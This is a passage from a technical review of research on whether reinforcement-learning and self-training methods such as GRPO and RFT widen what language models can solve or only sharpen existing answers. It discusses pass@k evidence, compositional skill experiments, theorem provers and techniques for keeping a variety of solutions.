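- **A new answer** is a correct answer to a problem that the base model doesn't solve within the budget. The argument addresses this meaning directly, and the counts of gained problems show that such answers were rare in the models tested.
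- **A new route** is a different way to solve a problem that the base model already solves. Pass@k can't detect one, so the argument leaves this possibility open.
- **A new combination** joins steps that the base model already takes separately. The argument covers it only when the combination brings an unsolved problem within reach, and the third premise makes it easy to mistake for old reasoning because each step looks familiar.
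- **New reliability** means solving a problem most of the time instead of rarely. The argument accepts that training provides this but doesn't count it as reasoning.

Treating reliability as a lesser kind of improvement makes less sense for long tasks than for a single short problem that anyone can retry and check. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time gets 20 steps in a row right about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 82%.

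## Evidence that training reaches problems the base model could not solve

Counts of solved problems on public models support the second premise of the reweighting argument, that trained models solve almost no problems that their base models cannot. Several studies report exceptions, but these are hard to establish. If a base model fails a problem in all 256 attempts, its chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as about 1.2% (at 95% confidence). An exception is therefore convincing only if the trained model solves the problem fairly often, or if coverage rises by more than chance would explain.

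### Longer training on more varied tasks

Liu, Diao and colleagues built the ProRL model to show that training can reach problems the base model could not solve. In *ProRL* (2025), they suggested that earlier experiments had covered too few subjects and stopped too soon for a model to discover anything new. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. A KL penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself, and they periodically replaced the copy with the latest version so that the model could keep changing.

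Training's effect on pass@k at large k depended on the task. On many mathematical benchmarks, where the base model already did well with enough attempts, pass@k stayed flat or fell. On some other tasks, it rose early in training and then levelled off. On programming problems and some puzzles, pass@k kept rising, including on puzzles that the base model had seemed completely unable to solve.

Some of these failures depended on how many attempts the base model was allowed. It solved part of the Boxnet planning task when Wu, Xuan and colleagues allowed thousands of attempts, though less of it than ProRL. In Yang's re-test with a high token limit, ProRL solved fewer competition mathematics problems than the base model when both had many attempts per problem. ProRL's gains on puzzles may be real, but it changed the training length, tasks and algorithm together, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

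### Combining skills the model already has

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what a public model saw before reinforcement learning. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by inventing the skills. The researchers wrote 25 short functions that transform a string, for example by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first solved problems with the code of each function in view. The researchers then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions with the code removed, so it had to remember what each function did. This fine-tuned model is the base model in what follows.

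In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names. A Level 2 problem applies one function to the output of another, a Level 3 problem chains three functions, and so on. Yuan and colleagues trained the model on one set of functions and tested it on combinations of the other functions. They compared GRPO with repeated RFT on the same Level 2 problems.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy at Level 2 | Accuracy at Level 3 |
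|---|---|---|
| GRPO on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Repeated RFT on Level 2 problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| GRPO on Level 2 problems | 64% | 27% |

Knowing the individual functions wasn't enough to solve problems that chained them. The first model in the table got about 90% of single-function problems right, so it should have solved about 81% of Level 2 problems if chaining them added no difficulty. GRPO on Level 2 problems also raised accuracy at Level 4, where the chains are deeper than any in the training set, from 1% to about 15%.

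The pass@k results depended on problem difficulty. At Levels 1 and 2, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew, much as it does on ordinary benchmarks. At Level 5, a model trained with GRPO on Levels 1 and 2 led the base model by about 4 points at one attempt and about 25 points at 1,024. About a quarter of the Level 5 problems had therefore become solvable in a practical number of attempts, a far larger change than in any of the counts on public models. Yuan and colleagues suspect that other studies missed such gains because their base models could already solve most of the test problems, so training gave little incentive to learn anything new.

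However, the base model may have been unusually bad at chaining functions because its first training stage used only single functions, which could have taught it to stop after one. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify answers to Level 3 problems, and more than half of the base model's failures ignored the chain entirely. After GRPO on Level 2 problems, this error disappeared, and the most common failure was misapplying a single function. Some of the improvement could therefore come from undoing an effect of the first stage.

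A transfer test shows that the model learned something beyond these particular functions. In Countdown, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved about 17% of Countdown problems with three numbers. Without further practice on Countdown, GRPO on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and GRPO that included chains of two functions raised it to 35%. A model that had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. But this test doesn't rule out the habit of stopping early as an explanation, because that habit could have affected both tasks.

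The failure of RFT is the most important result for self-training. The RFT model had the same problems and the same kind of verifier as the GRPO model, yet it did badly even on new problems at the level it had trained on, and further iterations hardly helped. One possible reason is that GRPO also learns from wrong answers, so it can directly discourage an answer that applies only one function. Another is that GRPO draws fresh samples at every step, while the RFT model went through only six iterations. Chaudhry's experiment on counting problems found a gap in the same direction, and its methods differed similarly in how often they refreshed their samples. Neither experiment separates the two explanations, so online RFT with frequent refreshes might do much better.

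### Which combinations training can reach

In other experiments too, practising skills separately seldom taught a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical generalization, reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on separate skills above 69%, but the models mostly failed on problems that needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found the same pattern, and also found that training on combined tasks improved both those tasks and the separate skills.

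A similar method works on less artificial problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. Models trained on these pairs did much better on chains of three problems than models trained on the original problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained on original problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
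| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These are average accuracies over eight answers, and the comparison is between two kinds of reinforcement learning. They show that the skill carries over to longer chains, but the base models might also have solved many of them with enough attempts.

How hard a combination is to learn depends on its structure as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represented each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than in training and with tree shapes they had not seen. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and trees that were deeper on the right remained difficult.

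Finding new methods is a harder test than combining learned skills in new ways, and the results are mostly negative. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write programs that simulate moving objects. The model's success rate jumped around step 200, and it could then combine features it had practised separately, such as gravity and a moving box. Its success rate stayed near zero on motion that required a different approach, such as perfectly periodic paths. Accuracy in *OMEGA* also stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

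### What the model needs before training starts

Reinforcement learning can teach a combination of skills only if the model sometimes gets it right, which is the sampling obstacle described in the previous section. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested this with chains of four string functions. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy was still below 3% after 80 million tokens of training. Supervised fine-tuning on compositional examples brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half the token budget. With an easier set of functions, accuracy was about 48% after fine-tuning and about 61% after reinforcement learning.

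A model also benefits from learning more than one method. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) controlled which methods a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned. The problems used arithmetic on eleven numbers that wraps around after the last one, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers so that the model couldn't rely on what it had learned before. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Both methods, working forward and working backward, can solve both kinds of problem, but working forward is easier for the first kind and working backward is easier for the second.

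One version of the model learned from forward solutions, another from backward solutions, and a third from a random mixture of both. All three solved about 80% of problems with two to five steps. They then trained with GRPO on problems with six to nine steps. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, while the mixed model reached at least 95%. It had learned to choose the method that suited each problem. Even when 90% of the training problems were better suited to forward reasoning, it kept using backward reasoning for the other 10%.

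The mixed model thus avoided the trade-off in Liu's no-free-lunch theorem. But the two kinds of problem here are very easy to tell apart, which may not be true of real mathematical problems.

None of the models came up with a method missing from its supervised data, which supports the view that training selects and improves existing methods. The experiment also shows a drawback of narrowing that pass@1 would not measure. Before reinforcement learning, the three models had about the same accuracy, but the one with two methods gained far more from the same training. If an early round of self-training removes a method that is rarely useful on easy problems, the model might be unable to learn to solve the harder problems that need it in later rounds.

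### Starting before supervised training

Most base models in studies of narrowing have already been trained on many worked solutions. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when reinforcement learning starts much earlier. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens of text, about a fifth of it mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they tried GRPO alone, supervised fine-tuning alone, and supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO on the same questions.

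After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose substantially. When supervised fine-tuning came first, as is usual, it raised pass@32, and GRPO then lowered pass@32 slightly while continuing to raise pass@1. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the earlier supervised training causes the sharpening seen in other studies. They reason that a model that has already seen solutions to the questions can only refine what it has learned, whereas one that hasn't must find its own solutions.

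From checkpoints trained on at least 10 billion tokens, GRPO alone reached roughly the same pass@32 as the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. The two differed mainly in where the coverage came from, since in the usual sequence most of it was present before GRPO began.

A rise in pass@32 is also compatible with reweighting when success is rare. Suppose a model solves every problem with probability 0.002. Its pass@32 is about 6%, but with 1,024 attempts it would solve 87% of the problems. If training raises the probability to 0.02, pass@32 becomes 48%, although the original model could already solve nearly all of those problems with more attempts. Bansal and colleagues tested at most 32 attempts, so their result doesn't show that GRPO reached problems the early model could not solve with hundreds.

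The gains were also unreliable from early checkpoints. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pre-training, some runs failed to improve, and the published curves show the successful ones. In one failed run from the 4-billion-token checkpoint, pass@1 hardly rose and pass@32 fell, even though the reward on the training problems looked almost the same as in a successful run.

On the harder MATH problems, GRPO alone still did worse than the usual sequence. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pre-training nearly closed this gap, but making the model four times larger did not. On GSM8K-style questions, using 64 samples per question instead of 5 made little difference to the final result.

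The variety of the supervised data had a larger effect. In the main experiment, the supervised model learned from one solution per question. When it learned from all the available solutions, about 23 per question, it beat GRPO at 8 and 32 attempts. Good solutions from outside the model therefore gave it coverage that it didn't gain from its own samples, which is consistent with the earlier results on distillation.

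### Gains hidden by losses

Pass@k at large k shows only the net change in problems solved, not how many were gained and how many were lost. In a 2026 study of overtraining, Chen and colleagues found that pass@256 fell late in training. They argue that under the usual RLVR settings the net change is bound to look bad, even if the model learns to solve new problems.

Their argument starts from the small number of answers sampled per problem. Suppose one of eight sampled answers is correct. If the true success probability p is 1/8, pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is within about 10^−15 of 1. A small increase in p raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. For k = 256, this factor is 256 at p = 0 and almost zero at p = 1/8. Further training on the problem can therefore make the model more reliable, but it can't noticeably raise pass@256 on that problem. The training can still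 strengthen habits that make other problems harder. Since most updates in standard training come from problems with at least one correct answer, most updates can't directly widen coverage.

One success in eight samples doesn't prove that p is near 1/8. A problem with p = 0.005 produces at least one success in eight samples about 4% of the time, and its pass@256 is only 72%. A group with no correct answers is even less informative, because a problem with a pass@256 of 99% still produces eight wrong samples 87% of the time. Many problems that look unsolvable after eight samples can therefore already be solved with 256.

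The argument also leaves out how training on one problem affects others. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the base model could already solve Level 2 problems with enough attempts, and after training on them it could solve Level 5 problems. Training on solved problems can therefore help a model solve new ones if it teaches something that harder problems require. This may happen less often on ordinary mathematical benchmarks, because the training problems don't systematically build up to the test problems.

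Chen and colleagues tracked individual test problems through 20 passes of standard RLVR on Qwen2.5-Math-7B to look for hidden gains. On three benchmarks outside the training set, the base model failed to solve 265 of 976 problems in 256 attempts at each problem.

| | After 2 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Initially unsolved problems now solved at least once | 70 of 265 | 38 of 265 |
| Solved at least twice | 27 | 17 |
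| Solved at least five times | 3 | 3 |

Many of the single successes could be luck. If a problem's success probability stayed the same, a single correct answer across the two sets of 256 attempts would fall in the later set half the time. Two correct answers would both fall there 25% of the time, and five would all fall there about 3% of the time. Only a handful of gains have strong support, and some of those could also be chance because the search covered 265 problems.

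Losses were more common than gains, and the evidence for them was stronger. After 20 passes, the trained model failed 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved, including 32 that the base model had solved at least five times. Standard training probably did enable the model to solve a few new problems, but it lost many more, and the number of newly solved problems fell by about half between the second pass and the last.

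### Training only on problems with no observed success

If updates on solved problems cause the losses, leaving those problems out should help. Chen and colleagues trained several versions of the model, each updated only on problems with a particular number of correct answers out of eight. Training only on problems with no correct answers raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more correct answers tended to lower pass@256, with larger drops as the number of correct answers rose.

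When every sampled answer is wrong, the model has no correct solution to imitate. The updates could only make those wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for all other answers, including correct ones that the model rarely writes. RFT and standard GRPO can't do this because they get no training signal from a group with no correct answers. The gain is evidence for learning from mistakes, and it may not occur with expert iteration.

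Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating. For each problem, it estimates how much a small increase in p would raise pass@k, averaged over the values of p that fit the observed number of correct answers. In the main experiment, with k set to 16, a problem got a weight of 6.0 if none of eight answers was correct, 2.1 for one, 0.66 for two and 0.19 for three. The method skipped problems with four or more correct answers. It also reduced the reward for correct answers to 30% of its usual size. The comparison method, W-RF, made the same reduction but trained on all problems.

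| Training | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | Minerva, pass@1 | Minerva, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| W-RF, 20 passes | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| W-RF, stopped after 5 passes | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| Boundary gating | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

Gating scored 1.4 to 1.8 points lower than W-RF on pass@1 and was 2.5 points behind GRPO on OlympiadBench, but it avoided the loss at 256 attempts. Stopping W-RF early also recovered much of that loss, with slightly lower pass@1 than gating.

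On these two benchmarks, the gated model preserved the base model's coverage at 256 attempts but did not widen it. On AIME 2025, it raised coverage from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems out of 30. Each method also had only one training run, so small differences are hard to trust.

### Counting only answers with valid reasoning

Another possible reason trained models look worse at large k is that the base model gets credit for right answers with bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoT-Pass@K to correct for this. It uses the usual pass@k estimator but counts an answer as correct only if the written reasoning (the chain of thought) is also accurate and complete.

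Checking the reasoning by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. It checked each solution several times, and they calculated the results in three ways, accepting a solution if any, most, or all of its checks approved it. They also read some of the judge's decisions on the hardest problems.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with a method related to GRPO, on five mathematical benchmarks. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model or overtook it as attempts increased. With CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning to be correct, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is especially useful because the problems were released after the base model's training data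 ended. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the difference was small because the base model also soon found sound solutions. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement.

Errors by the judge could explain part of the lead. If the judge wrongly rejects 30% of sound solutions, a model with only one sound solution in 1,024 attempts loses credit for that problem 30% of the time, while a model with a hundred almost never does. The metric therefore penalizes rare successes, which matter most for the base model at large k. False approvals instead give undeserved credit. If the judge accepts 2% of flawed solutions, a model that reaches the right answer a hundred times through flawed reasoning has an 87% chance of getting credit for the problem. A judge trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning might also accept long, explicit solutions more often than the terser ones some base models write.

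Yue and colleagues read their base models' solutions and reached the opposite conclusion. Their sample was tiny, and AIME has very few problems, so the disagreement is unresolved. Lucky guesses are also a poor explanation for the crossovers in programming. One programming result does favour training. Wen and colleagues note that the AceReason-Nemotron paper reported higher pass@k after training at up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting lead on a set of recent programming problems.

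Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions use sound reasoning and the rest use flawed reasoning. If sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20% of the time, 41% of all answers are right. With large groups of sampled solutions, GRPO then gives sound solutions an average weight of about +1.0 and flawed ones about −0.43, so sound reasoning becomes more common. This holds whenever sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to give the right answer, but only for problems in the training set.

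In the same example, 66% of the answers that pass the filter have sound reasoning, so one ideal round of RFT would raise the model's share of solutions with sound reasoning from 30% to 66%. A second round would add nothing, because the remaining flawed solutions also pass the verifier. Wen and colleagues saw a similar limit when they repeated the DAPO training. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

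More valid reasoning is a real improvement that ordinary pass@k doesn't measure. But it doesn't by itself show that the trained model solves problems the base model can't, because the base model may produce sound solutions too rarely for the judge to confirm.

### Proofs found over successive rounds

A proof checker removes this doubt because it accepts only valid proofs. In 2022, Polu and colleagues at OpenAI used expert iteration to train a model to prove theorems in Lean. In each round, the model searched for proofs and was trained on the ones it found. Given statements of varied difficulty, it proved progressively harder ones without human-written proofs of them. It also proved far more statements than search without further training did, using the same amount of computation.

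Later provers repeated the process on a much larger scale. Goedel-Prover (2025) trained a series of provers on a growing collection of proofs to produce an open model, and reported that each new prover proved many statements that its predecessors had not. Together, the provers solved 29,700 problems in Lean Workbook, a public collection, compared with 15,700 for earlier systems.

A rising total doesn't by itself show that training extended what the model can prove, because every round also adds attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a statement on each attempt and makes 16 attempts per round. Even if it never learns anything, its chance of having found a proof rises from 15% after the first round to 72% after the eighth. Polu and colleagues' comparison at equal computation is a better test, because the untrained search also got extra attempts. Training made the search much more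 productive in that comparison, though a far longer search without training might still have found the same proofs.

An AI proof of an open mathematical problem shows what a whole system can do, often with search, tools and human guidance. To find out how much of the result came from training, researchers would need to give the base model the same help and the same number of attempts.

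## Training changes that preserve the range of solutions

Whether narrowing is worth preventing depends on how people will use the trained model. If it gives one answer per question, users will rarely notice losing a solution it used to find once in five hundred attempts. The loss matters more when a system searches through many attempts, or when the model will train again and can learn only from problems it still sometimes solves.

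Extra attempts also help only if there is a way to pick out the correct answer. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, had a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 441 hard geometry problems 16 times each. At least one answer was right on 68.9% of the problems, but a vote weighted by a learned verifier selected the right answer on only 38.0%. The vote succeeded 5% of the time when the right answer appeared once, 14% when it appeared twice, and 76% when it appeared more often. Going from 8 attempts to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer by 8.6 percentage points, but raised accuracy after voting by only 0.1 points. Rare solutions are therefore most useful when a proof checker or unit tests can verify them.

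Some rare answers aren't worth keeping. Yue and Qu also used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to check the reasoning behind 195 correct answers, and it rated only 12 as following from the given facts. Some of its ratings may have been too strict, but a method that protects every answer with the right number will also protect those that are right by luck.

### Asking the model for different approaches

Independent samples mostly repeat a model's usual approach, so ordinary RFT data overrepresents it. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, tested whether more varied samples would make a better training set. Their base model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, and they trained it on programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. The procedure has three steps:

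1. Ask the model for several approaches to a problem. One version, called verbalized sampling, requests a list with an estimated probability for each approach. The other, GROOT, requests a tree of decisions, such as which algorithm to use and then which data structure, and selects different paths through it.
2. Give each approach back to the model in a separate prompt, as a hidden instruction, and have it write a full solution as if the idea were its own.
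3. Discard solutions that mention the instruction, run the unit tests, and train on the solutions that pass, with only the original problem as the prompt.

With four attempts per problem, GROOT solved 155 of the 1,833 training problems, compared with 42 for independent sampling. Gurung and colleagues estimate that independent sampling, even at a higher temperature, would have needed about 26 attempts per problem to match GROOT.

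The table shows results on two benchmarks not used for training, after one round of RFT. "Hard" problems are those the base model solved at most twice in 64 attempts.

| Training data | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@64 | All problems, pass@1 | All problems, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.2% | 5.2% | 21.8% | 34.3% |
| 4 independent samples per problem | 0.2% | 5.2% | 21.4% | 34.2% |
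| 64 independent samples per problem | 0.2% | 6.5% | 21.5% | 35.0% |
| 4 samples, GROOT | 1.4% | 15.5% | 20.6% | 40.9% |
| 4 samples, verbalized sampling | 1.8% | 17.5% | 20.9% | 42.0% |

The hard-problem results cover only problems on which the base model did badly, so a model that solved different problems, but no more of them overall, would still score higher there. The full test sets don't have this bias, and training on the varied data still raised pass@64 on them by 6.6 to 7.7 points, while lowering pass@1 by about a point. Ordinary RFT hardly changed either score, so there was no narrowing to prevent in this experiment, and the varied data instead widened the model's coverage. But ordinary RFT had little chance to do harm in a single round, with only 44 training examples in the four-sample version.

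The varied data also contained more correct solutions, but these can't be the main reason for the gain. When Gurung and colleagues trained the model only on varied solutions that had failed the unit tests, it still reached a pass@64 of 12.8% to 14.8% on the hard problems, while no model trained on its own independent correct samples exceeded 8.0%.

The model may have learned to try more approaches, but Gurung and colleagues didn't count the approaches it used after training. It may also have learned to reason for longer. When they doubled the limit on answer length to 16,000 tokens, pass@64 on the hard problems rose from 17.5% to 22.8% for the model trained with verbalized sampling, but only from 5.2% to 5.8% for the one trained on four independent samples. The shorter limit had apparently cut off many of the verbalized-sampling model's attempts.

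Gurung and colleagues then continued training with reinforcement learning, using the log p objective described earlier. The table shows pass@64 on the hard problems for Qwen and a second model, Nemotron3-Nano-4B. Each model has its own set of hard problems, so the two columns aren't comparable.

| Starting point | Qwen: before and after RL | Nemotron: before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.2% → 11.4% | 9.8% → 30.3% |
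| RFT on independent samples | 5.2% → 10.9% | 8.8% → 33.3% |
| RFT with GROOT | 15.5% → 18.0% | 19.9% → 31.0% |
| RFT with verbalized sampling | 17.5% → 16.0% | 20.8% → 33.6% |

The more varied Qwen models kept a clear lead. Nemotron's lead disappeared, and the main benefit was faster training. After verbalized sampling, it needed 28 steps of reinforcement learning to solve 40% of the hard validation problems within eight attempts, compared with 64 steps after ordinary RFT.

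The Qwen models also did better in a search that starts with 16 programs and repeatedly asks the model to combine four of them into a new one. On hard problems from the same source as the training data, ten rounds raised accuracy from 0.9% to 3.8% for the model trained on four independent samples per problem, and from 4.2% to 10.6% for the one trained with verbalized sampling. With Nemotron, no method was consistently best.

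### Keeping variety over several rounds

*DIVE* directly tests repeated self-training. It fine-tuned Mistral-7B on human solutions to math problems, then ran up to six rounds of self-training, each continuing from the previous model. Unlike plain RFT, these rounds use pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and they combine DPO with a term that makes the correct answer more likely.

In the ordinary version, variety fell from round to round, while accuracy within 50 attempts stayed about the same. Variety among correct answers fell by 43.8% on the easiest questions but by only 19.7% on the hardest. Accuracy may have held steady partly because variety fell most on easy questions, for which the model usually has more correct solutions than it needs.

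*DIVE* kept the answers from all earlier rounds, so the training data could still include solutions that the current model no longer produced. It also chose up to five pairs per question for variety. It first removed answers whose text embeddings were extreme outliers, because choosing only for variety can favour poor solutions. It then repeatedly added the answer that most increased the variety of the chosen set.

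The table compares ordinary self-training with the version with both changes, using the best round of each. The variety score is embedding diversity among correct answers.

| Dataset and samples per question in each round | Variety score | Accuracy, 1 attempt | Accuracy within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 10 | 0.111 → 0.132 | 70.4% → 70.7% | 97.6% → 97.5% |
| GSM8K, 50 | 0.106 → 0.152 | 71.8% → 72.2% | 97.5% → 97.2% |
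| MATH, 10 | 0.247 → 0.254 | 17.6% → 18.8% | 58.0% → 61.0% |
| MATH, 50 | 0.228 → 0.273 | 18.6% → 19.4% | 60.6% → 58.6% |

Variety increased in every case, but accuracy within 50 attempts didn't consistently rise. On GSM8K, accuracy had almost no room to improve, and on MATH, it fell by 2 points where variety increased most. The selection rule directly favored variety in the text, so it may mostly have preserved different wordings. But the model also produced more distinct sequences of equations on GSM8K, which suggests that the rule preserved some differences in method too.

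B-STaR, which did raise pass@32, adjusted how the model sampled its answers, while *DIVE* selected variety from answers the model had already given.

Another comparison tested whether a model can recover lost variety later. One version kept old answers, so its pool grew from 10 answers per question in the first round to 60 in the sixth. Another reached the same pool sizes by drawing more new answers each round, which took 210 samples per question in total instead of 60. The version that kept old answers stayed more varied. This supports the idea that a model that loses a solution in an early round is unlikely to recover it just by sampling more.

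Without the selection rule, the ordinary version was even less varied with 50 samples per question than with 10. The earlier calculation, in which larger samples preserve more routes, doesn't directly apply here because *DIVE* trained on at most five pairs per question in both cases. The larger sample did make it easier to find five pairs for questions with few correct or few incorrect answers, so the model may have trained on more pairs overall and lost variety for that reason.

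### Averaging early and late weights

A developer who saves only the last checkpoint may lose coverage that an earlier one had. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, combined two checkpoints by averaging each of their weights:

merged weights = ½ × early weights + ½ × late weights.

The result is a single model, which costs no more to run than either original.

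Researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B for ten passes over rephrased problems from GSM8K and MATH. The solutions came from an existing dataset, so the experiment didn't test self-training. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early. Averaging the checkpoint from the end of the first pass with a late one gave a model with higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and higher pass@k than the early one.

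Sampling half the answers from each checkpoint couldn't do this, because the resulting pass@1 would be halfway between theirs. The merged model must therefore have solved some problems more reliably than either checkpoint.

Dang and colleagues explain the effect on pass@k through the average error rate and its spread across problems. For two attempts, the relationship is exact:

pass@2 = 1 − (average error rate)² − (variance of the error rate across problems).

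Long fine-tuning lowered the average error rate but increased the variance across problems, because it pushed many of them toward being always solved or never solved. Raising the sampling temperature increased the average error rate and lowered the variance. Averaging the weights reduced both, but these results don't explain why.

The averaged models also did 5 to 7% better on competition mathematics when the answer was selected from up to 32 attempts by voting or a learned scoring model. Starting GRPO from the averaged model gave higher accuracy with less training data than starting from the final checkpoint or the earlier checkpoint with the best pass@4.

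In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) used the method in a large system for writing Lean proofs. They combined expert iteration with reinforcement learning, though the first training proofs came from other models. Late in both supervised training and reinforcement learning, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell. They therefore averaged the model with its base model after supervised training, started reinforcement learning from the result, and averaged again at the end.

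They tested several mixtures after reinforcement learning. As the base model's share increased, pass@1 fell, while pass@32 first rose and then fell. Averaging therefore gave up some pass@1 for more coverage, whereas Dang and colleagues improved both. The final 32-billion-parameter model proved 88.1% of the miniF2F test problems within 32 attempts and 92.2% within 8,192. These results can't be attributed to averaging alone, because reinforcement learning also skipped problems that the model solved more than 75% of the time, among other changes.

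These experiments suggest that much of the loss comes from how far training moves the weights, and that a developer can reverse part of the loss afterwards. Neither study measured the effect of averaging round by round, so it is unclear whether averaging would keep working over many rounds of RFT.

### Rewarding unlikely correct answers

The remaining methods change the objective and were tested with RLVR. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) examined GRPO's updates to find the cause of narrowing. They started with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a base model already trained to write Lean proofs through supervised learning, and trained it for one pass over 9,600 statements, with 32 attempts at each. GRPO raised the success rate when the model was allowed 1 to 16 attempts, but the base model did better with several hundred.

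He and colleagues ranked the attempts at each statement by their probability under the base model and checked which correct proofs became more likely after training. GRPO usually raised the probability of the most likely correct proofs, but almost never did so for the least likely ones. The objective itself doesn't favour common proofs, so they suspect the bias comes from how the optimizer follows it. This fits the earlier analysis in which small gradient steps favour the more common route.

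Their remedy reduces the reward for common correct answers. With G attempts ranked from 1 (most likely) to G (least likely), a correct proof earns

1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G,

and a wrong one earns 0. Suppose the first, second and fourth of four attempts are correct. Plain GRPO gives each correct proof a weight of +0.58. With the new reward, the weights are +0.36, +0.52 and +0.83, so the rarest proof gets the strongest push.

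On problems that the model almost always solves, the change can even make the most common correct proof less likely. If 31 of 32 attempts are correct, that proof gets a reward of about 0.76, below the group's average of about 0.85, so GRPO lowers its probability. This might explain why the method gave slightly lower success rates with one or two attempts.

The new reward substantially raised the success rate at large numbers of attempts. When He and colleagues combined it with two optimization steps per batch instead of one, the original pattern reversed, and rare correct proofs became more likely than common ones to gain probability. The second step helps because GRPO limits how far each batch can raise an answer's probability. Once the common proofs reach that limit, further steps act only on the rare ones.

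During the single pass, the untrained base model proved 7,707 of the 9,600 training statements, ordinary GRPO 7,860, and the combined method 8,065. The trained models attempted each statement before training on it, so their gains over the base model reflect skills learned from other statements. He and colleagues also used a stronger KL penalty in all the modified versions. They report that it helped prevent drops in performance at large numbers of attempts but didn't produce a substantial gain on its own.

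### A target that keeps every correct route

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the training objective, because the reverse divergence behind RLVR barely penalizes a model for losing a way to solve a problem. Their method trains the model to match the base model with its wrong answers filtered out. A parameter α moves the objective between the forward divergence behind RFT (α = 0) and the reverse divergence (as α approaches 1).

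The method computes a weight for each sampled correct answer:

(target probability / current probability)^(1 − α) − 1,

with a maximum of 10. A wrong answer gets −1, and the method then subtracts the average weight of the other answers to the same problem. Suppose a correct answer has become ten times rarer than the target says it should be. At α = 0.25 its weight is about +4.6. If it has become ten times too common, its weight is −0.82, almost as low as a wrong answer's. At α = 0.999, both weights are close to zero, so the method separates right from wrong but does almost nothing to restore a rare route.

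They used the same base model as He and colleagues, took 200 test problems from the same collection of Lean statements, and ran several competing methods.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| Reward for unlikely answers | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| Direct training on pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% |
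| Adjustable divergence, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| Adjustable divergence, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| Adjustable divergence, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| Adjustable divergence, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

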